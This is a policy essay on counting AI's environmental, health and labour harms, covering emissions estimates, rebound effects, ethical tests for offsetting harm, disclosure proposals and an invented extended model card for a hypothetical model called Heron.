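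The two kinds of AI are harder to separate than Joshi suggests. Scientists use chatbots to write the code for narrow tools, and profits from popular products can pay for research that earns nothing. AlphaFold, for example, came from a company whose parent makes most of its money from advertising. This gives a developer a reason to run some profitable products, but it doesn't justify crediting every video generator with the benefits of medical research.

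The benefits of AI also seldom depend on developing it in the most harmful way. Grok's answers would be no worse if every Southaven turbine had a catalyst, and OpenAI's filter would have worked just as well if all the people labelling text for it had known beforehand what they would read. The benefits can therefore excuse, at most, the harm that remains after a developer has taken reasonable precautions.

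### How much carbon could AI save?

Most attempts to test the third premise concern the climate, because researchers can measure both the harm and the benefit in tonnes of emissions. Stern and colleagues estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, more than the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from the electricity that all data centres use. They rated low-carbon products on price, appeal and availability, judged how far AI might improve each rating, and estimated the resulting sales from how earlier technologies spread.

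About 1.8 billion tonnes of the saving would come from electricity, where better forecasting and grid management could get up to 20% more out of wind and solar farms. Cars would contribute 0.5 to 0.6 billion, mainly through sharing. The rest would come from substitutes for meat and dairy, which account for more than half of the highest estimate. In that scenario, AI helps make the substitutes tastier and as cheap as the originals, and they take 27% to 50% of the market instead of 8% to 14%. This is a bold forecast of what people will eat in nine years. Without food, the saving would be about 2.3 billion tonnes, which still exceeds the highest estimate for data centres.

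The International Energy Agency's *AI and climate change* is more cautious. It estimates that existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times the agency's main forecast for data-centre emissions. This assumes companies overcome most of the barriers to using these applications, such as missing data and a shortage of skills. The agency says nothing now under way would ensure this, and the actual effect could be marginal.

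These savings would also come later than the emissions they are supposed to offset. MIT Sloan's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* describes work by John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk, who stress that even promising inventions take years to leave the laboratory. A tonne avoided in 2040 can cancel most of the long-run warming from a tonne emitted today, but it can't undo the extra warming in between or help people who breathed the exhaust in 2026.

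### Rebound effects

Efficiency can save less than expected because it makes things cheaper and people then use more of them. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose AI plans a delivery firm's routes so well that each parcel takes 10% less fuel. If lower prices then bring in 4% more parcels, fuel use falls by only 6.4%, and the firm loses about a third of the expected saving. If they bring in 12% more, fuel use rises slightly. William Stanley Jevons noticed such a rise in the nineteenth century, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

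*Expert Assessment* calls rebound one of the best-supported ways in which AI harms the environment. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review, finds that research on AI's systemic effects is limited and mostly conceptual. Both can be right, because economists have measured rebound for decades in cars and heating but hardly at all in AI. In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell concluded that rebound usually cancels less than 30% of the direct savings from more efficient household heating and cars in rich countries. Stern and colleagues left rebound out of their estimates, but taking 30% off the lowest would still leave 2.2 billion tonnes, so rebound on the scale seen in heating and cars wouldn't overturn their result.

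If AI makes the world richer, that growth might add to the environmental harm, because people will buy more, including things that take fossil fuels to make. Sterman and Turliuk found that a 25% increase in world output would raise expected warming in 2100 from 3.3°C to 3.6°C (MIT Sloan, 2026).

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, used DICE, a well-known economic model of climate change, to assess the combined effect of data centres, economic growth and AI's emissions savings. They assumed that governments do little about emissions. In their model, AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 if it affects growth about as much as earlier computing did, and 0.8°C if it brings a new industrial revolution. To offset this warming, AI applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% in the first case and 90% in the second.

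In the second case, computing alone adds 40 billion tonnes of emissions in 2100, more than the world now emits from burning fuel. That would take 75 years of explosive growth with hardly any climate policy, so the case is better read as a warning than as a forecast. The IEA expects a smaller effect in the near term, because AI should mostly increase growth in services and in rich countries, where extra income adds less to energy use. It estimates that this growth could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while known uses of AI could save about 3% if the barriers fall, so either effect could be larger.

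### Cheaper oil and gas

If developers credit AI with its customers' good uses, they have to count the harmful ones too. Oil companies use AI to find deposits, place wells and extract more from old fields. IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could cut the cost of drilling new US wells by about 30% and increase recoverable reserves by 8% to 20%. Atkin's *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (2026) reports that Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced a partnership in 2019 that they said could raise production by up to 50,000 barrels a day. Burning that much oil would emit nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, though some of that oil would replace oil produced elsewhere.

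Will and Holly Alpine, two former Microsoft employees who now campaign on the subject, worked with two economic modellers to estimate AI's net effect on emissions. They collected evidence on how much AI raises productivity in fossil fuels and in renewables, then ran 64 scenarios through a model of the world economy. Public Citizen, a campaign group, reports the result as a net increase of 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year, 3.3 to 13.3 times the emissions of data centres. With the IEA's figure of 180 million tonnes for data centres, the ratio would be about 2.6 to 10. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI did not raise fossil-fuel productivity. The model leaves out possible breakthroughs such as fusion power, which one adviser to the study thought nobody could sensibly predict.

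The main dispute is whether cheaper extraction makes people burn more oil. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks AI could unlock an extra trillion barrels, but its senior analyst Andrew Latham says the world already has plenty for any likely demand. In Axios' *AI could unleash a trillion more barrels of oil* (2025), he concludes that the change may have no effect on emissions from oil consumption. That seems too strong, because prices influence demand, and if AI makes oil cheaper to produce, some of the savings will probably reach drivers and factories. But reserves don't set demand, so Latham's point is still a good reason not to count every extra barrel as extra emissions.

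| Estimate | Change in emissions per year | What it leaves out or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues, 2035 | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes less | Leaves out rebound and AI in polluting industries |
| IEA, 2035 | 1.4 billion tonnes less | Assumes wide adoption; leaves out breakthroughs |
| The Alpines' study | 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes more | Leaves out breakthroughs in clean energy |
| Ye and colleagues, 2100 | 14 to 49 billion tonnes more | Assumes weak climate policy |

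The first two rows don't subtract data centre emissions, and the third covers only energy production, so the rows can't simply be added up. But they make it hard to claim with any confidence that AI will offset its own carbon emissions.

The third premise is better supported when benefits and harms are measured in money. Ye and colleagues find that climate costs cancel about a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic gains, which leaves the world richer overall. With a well-chosen carbon tax, they cancel less than 4%. BusinessWorld's *Economic output gains from AI likely to outweigh emissions cost, says IMF* reports that the International Monetary Fund also expects the gains to exceed the social cost of the extra emissions, which it called minor by comparison. Neither calculation includes trauma among data workers. DICE treats humanity as one representative household, so it can't distinguish a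 gain that everyone shares from one that goes to shareholders while farmers lose their crops.

### Compensation that nobody pays

The least controversial kind of improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any large project qualifies. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay that compensation.

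Suppose a developer runs gas turbines for a summer. The developer and its customers gain $3 million, and each of 1,000 households downwind would need $2,000 to be as well off as before.

| | Developer and customers | Each household | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer compensates the households | +$1 million | $0 | +$1 million |
| The developer pays nothing | +$3 million | −$2,000 | +$1 million |

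The project passes the Kaldor-Hicks test in both rows because the total is the same, but only the first row is a Pareto improvement. A developer that cites the total to justify the second row is relying on compensation it never paid.

Hicks also proposed asking whether the losers could afford to pay the winners to give up the project. Under this test, people who are too poor to pay can appear to consent to the harm. Suppose the harm is worse and each household would need $4,000 in compensation. The losses then total $4 million, and the project fails Kaldor's version. But if each household can spare only $500, together they could offer at most $500,000, so the project still passes Hicks's version.

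The usual defence of the test is that people who lose from one project will gain from others, so nearly everyone does well if governments approve projects whose total gains exceed their total losses. That is reasonable when losses fall more or less at random, but much less so when the same places keep losing. Coal smoke from Virginia's data centres reaches West Virginia year after year, and people there get no more use of the chatbots than anyone else. A government could also tax the winners and help the losers later, which is often cheaper than settling each project separately, but the defence then depends on whether the government actually does so.

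### Serious harm without consent

No compensation can make up for some harms, such as death. In such cases, the fourth premise depends on whether benefits to some people can justify serious harm to others who never agreed to it.

Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, say that benefits can offset harm. If a data centre's work saves 100 lives and its exhaust kills four people, they would build it. But they would also consider running it on cleaner power, and would choose that if it did more good than any other use of the money. Most consequentialists also think that a dollar matters more to a poor household than to a shareholder, which the Kaldor-Hicks test ignores.

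Philosophers who start from rights deny that one person's gain can simply cancel another's loss. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a person may accept some pain for their own later good, but that society consists only of separate people, and using one of them to benefit others does that person no good. In an example from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a worker at a television station is trapped under equipment that gives him painful shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

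Scanlon's example of the trapped worker is a good analogy for AI used in entertainment, but a poor one for AI used in medicine. If AI helps to cure a disease, the patients' lives are at stake too. Pollution also differs from the worker's case because it spreads a small risk over many people. Han and colleagues' high estimate for all US data centres implies that the average American's yearly risk of death from their pollution is about one in 270,000, compared with about one in 8,500 from road accidents. If exposing people to a risk that small always violated their rights, driving would have to be banned too.

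The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it can be acceptable to expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The risk to the average American plausibly meets this condition, since data centres also handle everyone's bank records and films. That is much harder to claim for a family in South Memphis, which lives under the plume and had no vote in Mississippi, or for the children in Guiyu. Benefits to strangers would not be enough to justify the risk to them. A developer would need to reduce that risk as far as it reasonably can, offer them something in return and give them a say. Consequentialists and defenders of rights disagree about the harm that remains after that, but neither has grounds to excuse a developer for leaving out a cheap precaution.

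### Young workers and lost jobs

The question of who gains and who loses is harder for jobs than for pollution, because job losses can come from exactly what makes AI useful. In Ye and colleagues' model, automation is one of the two ways AI increases growth, and it also shifts income from workers to the owners of capital.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 6% overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower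 than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, a gap that had grown from 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no such gap.

Employers mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help them work. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and Britain.

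It is less clear that AI is the cause. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks once the team accounts for education, and it is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Some economists suspect other causes, such as rising interest rates, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after accounting for rates and excluding technology firms. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also distinguishes being exposed to AI from being able to adapt to it, since a worker with savings and other skills may lose a job without lasting harm.

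Even if AI caused the whole gap, it wouldn't follow that developers had wronged anyone. If a new café takes half of an old café's customers, the old café's owner may suffer badly, but she had no right to those customers. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that disappointed competitors have no claim to protection unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Similarly, a graduate whom nobody hires has lost an opportunity that employers were free to withhold. Soot is different because it damages people's bodies without their permission.

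Mill's exceptions matter, though. A company would deceive trainees if it told them they were learning a career while it recorded their work to train a replacement. And if a developer violated people's rights by training a model on their work, those people would have a complaint even if they kept their jobs.

The café comparison also fails at a large scale. One owner can find other work, but if many employers stop hiring beginners at once, those beginners may have few other places to go. Each firm saves money by letting others train the next generation, and in ten years they may all be short of experienced staff. No single employer or developer can fix that, so it is a matter for public policy. The offsetting argument supports government action, because if the gains are several times the losses, the winners can afford to pay for training, wage insurance or a first job.

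*Position* (2026) proposes one source of money, a tax on the tokens that AI models process. Opponents of the tax say that higher prices would discourage useful applications. In response, the paper proposes starting the tax only once AI produces transformative growth. Waiting protects the benefits, but it wouldn't help a 23-year-old who can't find a first job before then.

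## Proposals for wider harm accounting

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several ways to record the harms that system cards leave out. These proposals can be compared by the harms they cover, the boundaries they draw, the units they use and the decisions that depend on their results. The decisions probably matter most, because even a careful figure does little good if nobody has to act on it.

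### Energy figures for buyers

Salesforce, a business software company, has begun to add energy and carbon figures to some of its model cards. Its *Measuring AI's Environmental Impact* describes estimates for the main training run, later tuning and everyday use, based on the type of chip, how heavily and how long it was used, and the region of the data centre. The three models it names, First Name Match, Account Match and TextEval, appear to be narrow tools that probably use far less electricity than a leading chatbot.

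Salesforce points out that models with similar performance can have very different footprints, so a customer could use the figures to choose between them. But customers can make that comparison only if rival developers publish figures too, and the latest cards from OpenAI and Anthropic have none. The new section also covers only energy and carbon, leaving out water, air pollution and data work.

Developers now have a common method. In February 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, published what it calls the first international guidelines for measuring AI's full environmental footprint (ITU, 2026). The European standards body ETSI prepared an equivalent text, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026). An assessor who follows the method first chooses a functional unit, the amount of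 useful work that the footprint refers to. For text, the unit could be a certain number of tokens in the prompt, the answer and the model's hidden reasoning. With this unit, a developer can't make a reasoning model look efficient by counting only the words that users see.

The assessor must also report training separately from everyday use, test how much the result depends on its assumptions, and divide the impact of a shared data centre among its users according to their use. The method also requires a developer that credits a model with saving emissions to name the user and the use, describe what would have happened without the model, and look for indirect effects.

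Two of its rules are more convenient for developers. Climate change is the only impact that every assessment must include, although ETSI recommends covering more. ETSI also prefers market-based emissions figures, which reflect a company's clean power contracts, over figures based on the grid average. Luccioni and colleagues recommend the opposite. A developer could therefore comply fully while publishing a carbon figure close to zero and nothing about water or air pollution.

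The European Commission's study of AI energy use could lead to a simple public label for buyers. According to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026), the Commission consulted developers in April and May 2026. It asked them whether they could get the necessary data and which performance measures would be suitable. Digital Watch reports that the EU's AI Office will publish only a summary of the combined answers.

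An energy label for AI models would have to refer to standard tasks on standard equipment, because a model's electricity use depends on the task, the server and how many requests the server handles at once. Fridges are easier to label because they all do much the same job, and a given fridge uses about as much electricity in one kitchen as in another. A coarse label for models could still be useful. The Sustainable AI Group found that the choice of model could change the energy used for the same task by a factor of more than 30. Five grades, each covering a doubling of energy use, would span a 32-fold difference, and errors of 20% or 30% would seldom move a model by more than one grade.

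### Two voluntary schemes at the UN

In June 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. In *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week* (2026), he asked every major AI company to measure and publish its systems' carbon, water and land footprints, and to commit to running every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. The aim is to make the figures comparable across companies, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026).

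Participation is voluntary and the announcement added no legal requirements, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI's Environmental Footprint* (2026). By early December, no major developer appeared to have joined publicly. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the next Secretary-General will have to decide whether to continue the request.

Turkey hosted the UN climate conference, COP31, in November and launched a second scheme there with the ITU. Signatories to the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* promise to power AI more cleanly, buy and manage it responsibly, support reporting of its environmental impacts and help poorer countries use it for climate work. The pledge's aims are "voluntary and non-prescriptive", and it creates no new obligations. Governments can also select further options in an annex, including one to "progressively request" environmental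 data from AI providers.

The pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, nine of them from countries, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Apart from South Korea, the countries were small, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse it. A Turkish minister reported 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments in Anadolu's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026).

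Unlike Guterres's initiative, which has clear terms but apparently no participants, the Antalya pledge has signatories but is vague. The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, welcomed the pledge's direction but criticised its lack of accountability. WRI's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) also objects that the pledge has no commitment to involve communities in decisions about data centres and no safeguards for water or air quality. Signatories will first review their progress at the next conference in late 2027. Alibaba's disclosures offer an easy test before then, since it was one of the ten companies that disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

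### Making a release depend on the result

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, propose much stronger measures. Developers would have to complete a standard life-cycle assessment and an assessment of wider risks before they released a model, deployed it at scale or built major new infrastructure. Independent checks would replace self-reporting, and each assessment would include a proportionality test that weighs social benefits against environmental harm and injustice.

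European courts usually test proportionality in three steps, asking whether a measure serves its purpose, whether a less harmful one would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining harm. The second step would suit AI well, because an official could ask whether the developer considered a cleaner site, a smaller model or better terms for its data workers. The third would be very hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody knows at release what people will use it for, and researchers disagree about whether AI as a whole raises or lowers emissions. Schön and colleagues themselves stress how uncertain any figures for systemic risks are.

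An assessment at release also comes too late to prevent harm from training, because the training is already finished. Assessments would work better for new infrastructure, since officials can still change the site or the power source.

In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023), Bogdana Rakova and Roel Dobbe argue that an algorithm's environmental effects come from its relations with institutions, people and ecosystems, so an auditor who examines only the software will miss them. They want audits to start from the places where harm occurs and examine each one separately, to draw on more kinds of evidence, including what residents know, and to give people a way to seek redress. Their framework is a set of questions for the groups involved and doesn't produce a score.

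Auditors using this method in Southaven could have asked who lived under the turbines' exhaust, who was monitoring the air and whether people in Tennessee had any way to object. But a large model may run at a dozen sites, and interviews from that many places are hard to combine or to compare with those for a rival model. This method seems best for the few sites where initial figures or a complaint suggest serious local harm.

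### Duties on companies

Human-rights due diligence applies to a company's contracts and suppliers. It ranks harms by severity, which depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can remedy it. The company addresses the most severe harms first and doesn't have to calculate a total. This suits data work, where a total would be hard to interpret.

France has had a law of this kind since 2017. It requires the country's largest companies to publish a plan each year to prevent serious harm in their operations and supply chains, and courts can order them to improve it. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to map its risks better. The law also covers Teleperformance, the French outsourcing firm that employed some of the African content moderators. In 2019 the legal group Sherpa and the union federation UNI gave Teleperformance formal notice about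 its plan.

The EU's weakened directive on due diligence won't apply until 2029. Whether it covers a company based outside the EU depends on the company's sales there, not its number of employees. That matters for AI because a developer can spend billions on computing with a fairly small staff.

Companies could also disclose these harms in their corporate reports. A prospectus for US investors covers pollution only if it threatens the company's finances. Under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, a company also has to report its important effects on people and the environment, even if they cost it nothing. Accountants call this double materiality. The reporting standards cover topics such as pollution, water, workers at suppliers and affected communities, so they could include nearly everything that system cards omit.

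Early in 2026 the EU limited this directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Large foreign companies start later, with reports covering 2028. Each report describes a whole company, so Google's would combine Gemini with search, maps and video. A reader could learn whether Google's water use was rising but couldn't use the report to choose between models.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025. It found that 27% had a law, policy or strategy on AI's environmental effects, and that 83% of these documents were not binding. That suggests only about six countries had binding rules. The EU has more members than that, so the index apparently doesn't count the AI Act's energy documentation requirements as an environmental rule in each member state. Thirty-nine countries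 had some framework to protect workers from AI's effects. Probably fewer than 39 had one that benefits data workers, because this category also includes matters such as surveillance and job losses.

| Proposal | Harms covered | Boundary | Unit | What depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's model cards | Energy, carbon | One model's training and use | Estimated energy and emissions | A customer's choice |
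| Possible EU label | Energy, emissions | Training and use, still under study | Perhaps a grade | A customer's choice |
| Guterres's initiative | Carbon, water, land | All of a company's AI systems | A footprint for each | Nothing directly |
| Antalya pledge | Energy, water, materials, waste | Each signatory decides | Each signatory's own commitments | Nothing directly |
| Assessment before release | Environmental and social harms, including indirect ones | Whole life cycle and wider effects | Mixed | Release, deployment, construction |
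| Rakova and Dobbe's audits | Harms to people and ecosystems in a place | The system and its surroundings | Answers to questions | Redress, if someone provides it |
| Human-rights due diligence | Harm to people | Operations and suppliers | Severity | Contracts and remedies |
| EU company reports | Effects on people, the environment and profits | The company and its suppliers | Mixed | Decisions by investors and lenders |

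### An extended card for an invented model

Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron, which it trained on 20,000 rented chips for 60 days. Each day in its first year, Heron handles 200 million chat exchanges, which use an average of 0.5 watt-hours each, and 5 million agent sessions, which use an average of 40 watt-hours each. Training and experiments run at one data centre, site A, and everyday use runs at another, site B. All the figures in this card are invented but consistent with published estimates.

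| Entry and boundary | First-year figure (range) | People most affected | Who can supply it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, with cooling | 43 gigawatt-hours (35–52) | Other electricity customers near site A | Developer and operator | Head of computing |
| Experiments and abandoned runs, with cooling | 60 gigawatt-hours (45–80) | Other electricity customers near site A | **Developer alone** | Head of computing |
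| Everyday use, with cooling | 110 gigawatt-hours (100–120) | Other electricity customers near site B | Operator for the total; **developer alone** for the number and type of uses | Head of product |
| Carbon dioxide from all this electricity | 75,000 tonnes by grid average (60,000–90,000); 21,000 after clean power contracts | People exposed to heat, floods and crop failure | Operator and utilities | Head of computing |
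| Share of making the hardware | 8,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide (3,000–15,000); 50 tonnes of worn-out servers | People near mines, factories and scrapyards | Chip makers, operator and recyclers | Head of purchasing |
| Cooling water, for each site and month | 180,000 cubic metres (170,000–190,000) | Households on the same water supply | Operator | Head of computing |
| Early deaths from power-station pollution, for each county | 0.5 (0.2–1.2) | People downwind, by income and race | Outside researchers, using the electricity figures for each site | Chief executive |
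| Data workers at contractors | 1,400 people in three countries; lowest take-home pay $2.60 an hour | The workers | Contractors | Head of data |
| Exposure to graphic material | 180 people, daily; all warned in writing before they signed; 12 months of counselling after they leave | The workers | Contractor for the people; **developer alone** for what it sends them | Head of data |

A published card would need names in place of the job titles used here. The last column lists only the developer's staff, so that a resident or worker who reads the card has someone to write to, even if another company has the data. The operator's staff would still be responsible for the meters and generators.

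Few entries can come only from the developer, but those few are important. Heron's experiments used more electricity than its final run, so a card that covered only the final run would leave out more than half of the electricity used in development. Agent sessions are about 2% of uses but account for two-thirds of the electricity in everyday use, and an operator can't see this split from its meter.

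Some of the entries could help the developer decide what to change. Experiments don't have to run close to customers, so the developer could move them to a cleaner grid. Moving them from a grid that emits 350 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour to one that emits 50 would avoid 18,000 tonnes a year. The entry on pay would let a labour inspector or a customer ask why the lowest rate is $2.60.

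### Counting the same tonne twice

If site B emits 100,000 tonnes and Heron accounts for 60% of its use, the operator will report 100,000 tonnes and the developer 60,000. Anyone who adds the two reports will get 160,000 tonnes, which counts 60,000 twice. Corporate carbon accounting allows this overlap on purpose, because each report covers emissions that one company could help to reduce. Readers can avoid the double counting if the card names its sites and operators. National statistics should use only the operators' figures.

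Impacts are harder to account for when one model is built from another. ETSI would divide the impact of training a large model among its expected uses and the models derived from it. This division depends on guesses about the future, which ETSI advises treating with caution. Until those guesses improve, the developer of the original model could report the impact of the whole training run, and developers of derived models could name the original and report only the impact they added.

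It would be worse if each company left the tonne to the other, because then it would appear in no public account at all.

### Trade secrets and false precision

Competitors could use the electricity figure for Heron's final run to estimate how much computing it took. The developer could give an independent auditor the exact figure and publish only a range, such as 30 to 100 gigawatt-hours. It could also delay publication by six months, by which time the information would be less useful to rivals. Neither measure is necessary for disclosures about water use, workers' pay or the warnings given to workers.

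The law already limits secrecy about pollution. Under the US Clean Air Act, companies can't withhold emissions data from the public as a trade secret, and EU law has a similar rule for information requested from public authorities. Data on electricity and water use is less open. The EU has collected these figures from all but the smallest data centres since 2024, but it publishes only combined totals.

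Some people worry more that a card would make guesswork look like measurement. ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025), a review of existing methods, found large inconsistencies and widespread reliance on indirect estimates of energy use. Developers can address this by publishing ranges, rounding the numbers and stating which ones come from a meter. Han and colleagues found that the health cost of the same training run could differ more than tenfold between two sites, so an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of two is still accurate enough to choose between them, though not to rank two developers whose results differ by 10%.

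The entry for early deaths is the easiest to misread, because 0.5 is a statistical estimate that means about one death every two years. Outside researchers should calculate this figure, since the developer's staff would have an interest in the result.

### Putting a price on a death

If every entry were in dollars, a developer could add them up and compare the total with its revenue. But the health cost per death varies between studies. Dividing the health costs by the deaths gives about $17 million in Han and colleagues' high-growth scenario and about $11 million in Qiang and colleagues' main estimate for Southaven, probably in part because the studies don't include the same illnesses.

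The prices assigned to harms also vary between countries. Poor people can pay less to reduce a risk, so a death in Kenya would count for much less than one in Virginia. A global total in dollars would therefore be unjust.

Refusing to set any price is also dangerous, because unpriced harms, including deaths, can easily be ignored when they are compared with costs in dollars. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued limits for new gas turbines without putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air, saying the estimates were too uncertain. It still reported companies' costs in dollars.

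The card should therefore report deaths, pay and water separately, each in its own units and with its location. A developer can put a price on these harms when it has to decide whether a precaution is worth the money. At $11 million to $17 million per death, Heron's pollution does $5.5 million to $8.5 million of damage a year. Controls that removed most of it for $2 million would be worth buying, whichever price per death the developer chose.

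### Does disclosure change anything?

Meta has published more about training emissions than almost any other large developer, but it continues to build very large data centres. Readers may also ignore a long model card, or companies may improve what they have to report and neglect the rest.

There is good evidence from mining that where a company publishes a figure can matter. Since 2010, US law has required listed companies that own mines to include their safety records in their financial reports, although they were already public elsewhere. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett studied the effect in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). Compared with other mines, those owned by listed companies had 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries after the change, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. Investors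 and managers apparently paid more attention to the safety records once these appeared in reports they already read.

AI developers may respond less than mine owners, who can fix their own tunnels, because a developer may have to persuade a landlord to make changes. It also helped that the mines' records came from government inspectors. A developer writing its own model card has more freedom to choose flattering figures, which is a strong reason for the independent checks that Schön and colleagues want.

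Disclosure is more likely to work if someone has to use it. A government could refuse to buy AI services without a completed card; the annex to the Antalya pledge hints at a milder version of this. A permit office could ask for the water entry before approving a site. The developer's board could require managers to give a written reason whenever they choose a site that does more harm than an available alternative at a similar price.

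### Small developers

A full life-cycle assessment would be an unreasonable burden for three people who adapt an open model. If they run eight chips for a week at 1.5 kilowatts each, they use about 2,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in ten weeks. They could report the chip type, hours and region in one line. ETSI also lets assessors leave out minor processes and use published data where they lack their own measurements.

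Even the fuller version need not take much work once the tools exist. Salesforce says that Anne Do integrated the measurements into its model cards during an internship, although she could draw on the company's staff and data.

The threshold for the environmental entries should depend on the amount of computing. A computing threshold would be wrong for labour, because a small company with few chips can still pay people to sort violent videos. Any developer that buys such work should report what warning, pay and counselling the workers receive.

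### A separate document

Putting these accounts in the safety framework would give them more force, since a framework can delay a release. But a delay is a clumsy remedy for pollution, and stopping Heron's release would not recover the electricity used to train it.

A separate account, updated every year, would suit these harms better, because most of them continue for as long as people use the model. That account might go unread, but a one-page summary in the system card would give customers and journalists the main figures on the day of release, and the safety framework could refer readers to the full account.

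The developer should draft the first version of its harm account long before release. When it signs the contracts for computing and data work, it can still choose the site, ask for pollution controls and set a minimum wage. It could use estimates at that stage and replace them with measurements as meter readings and payroll records become available.
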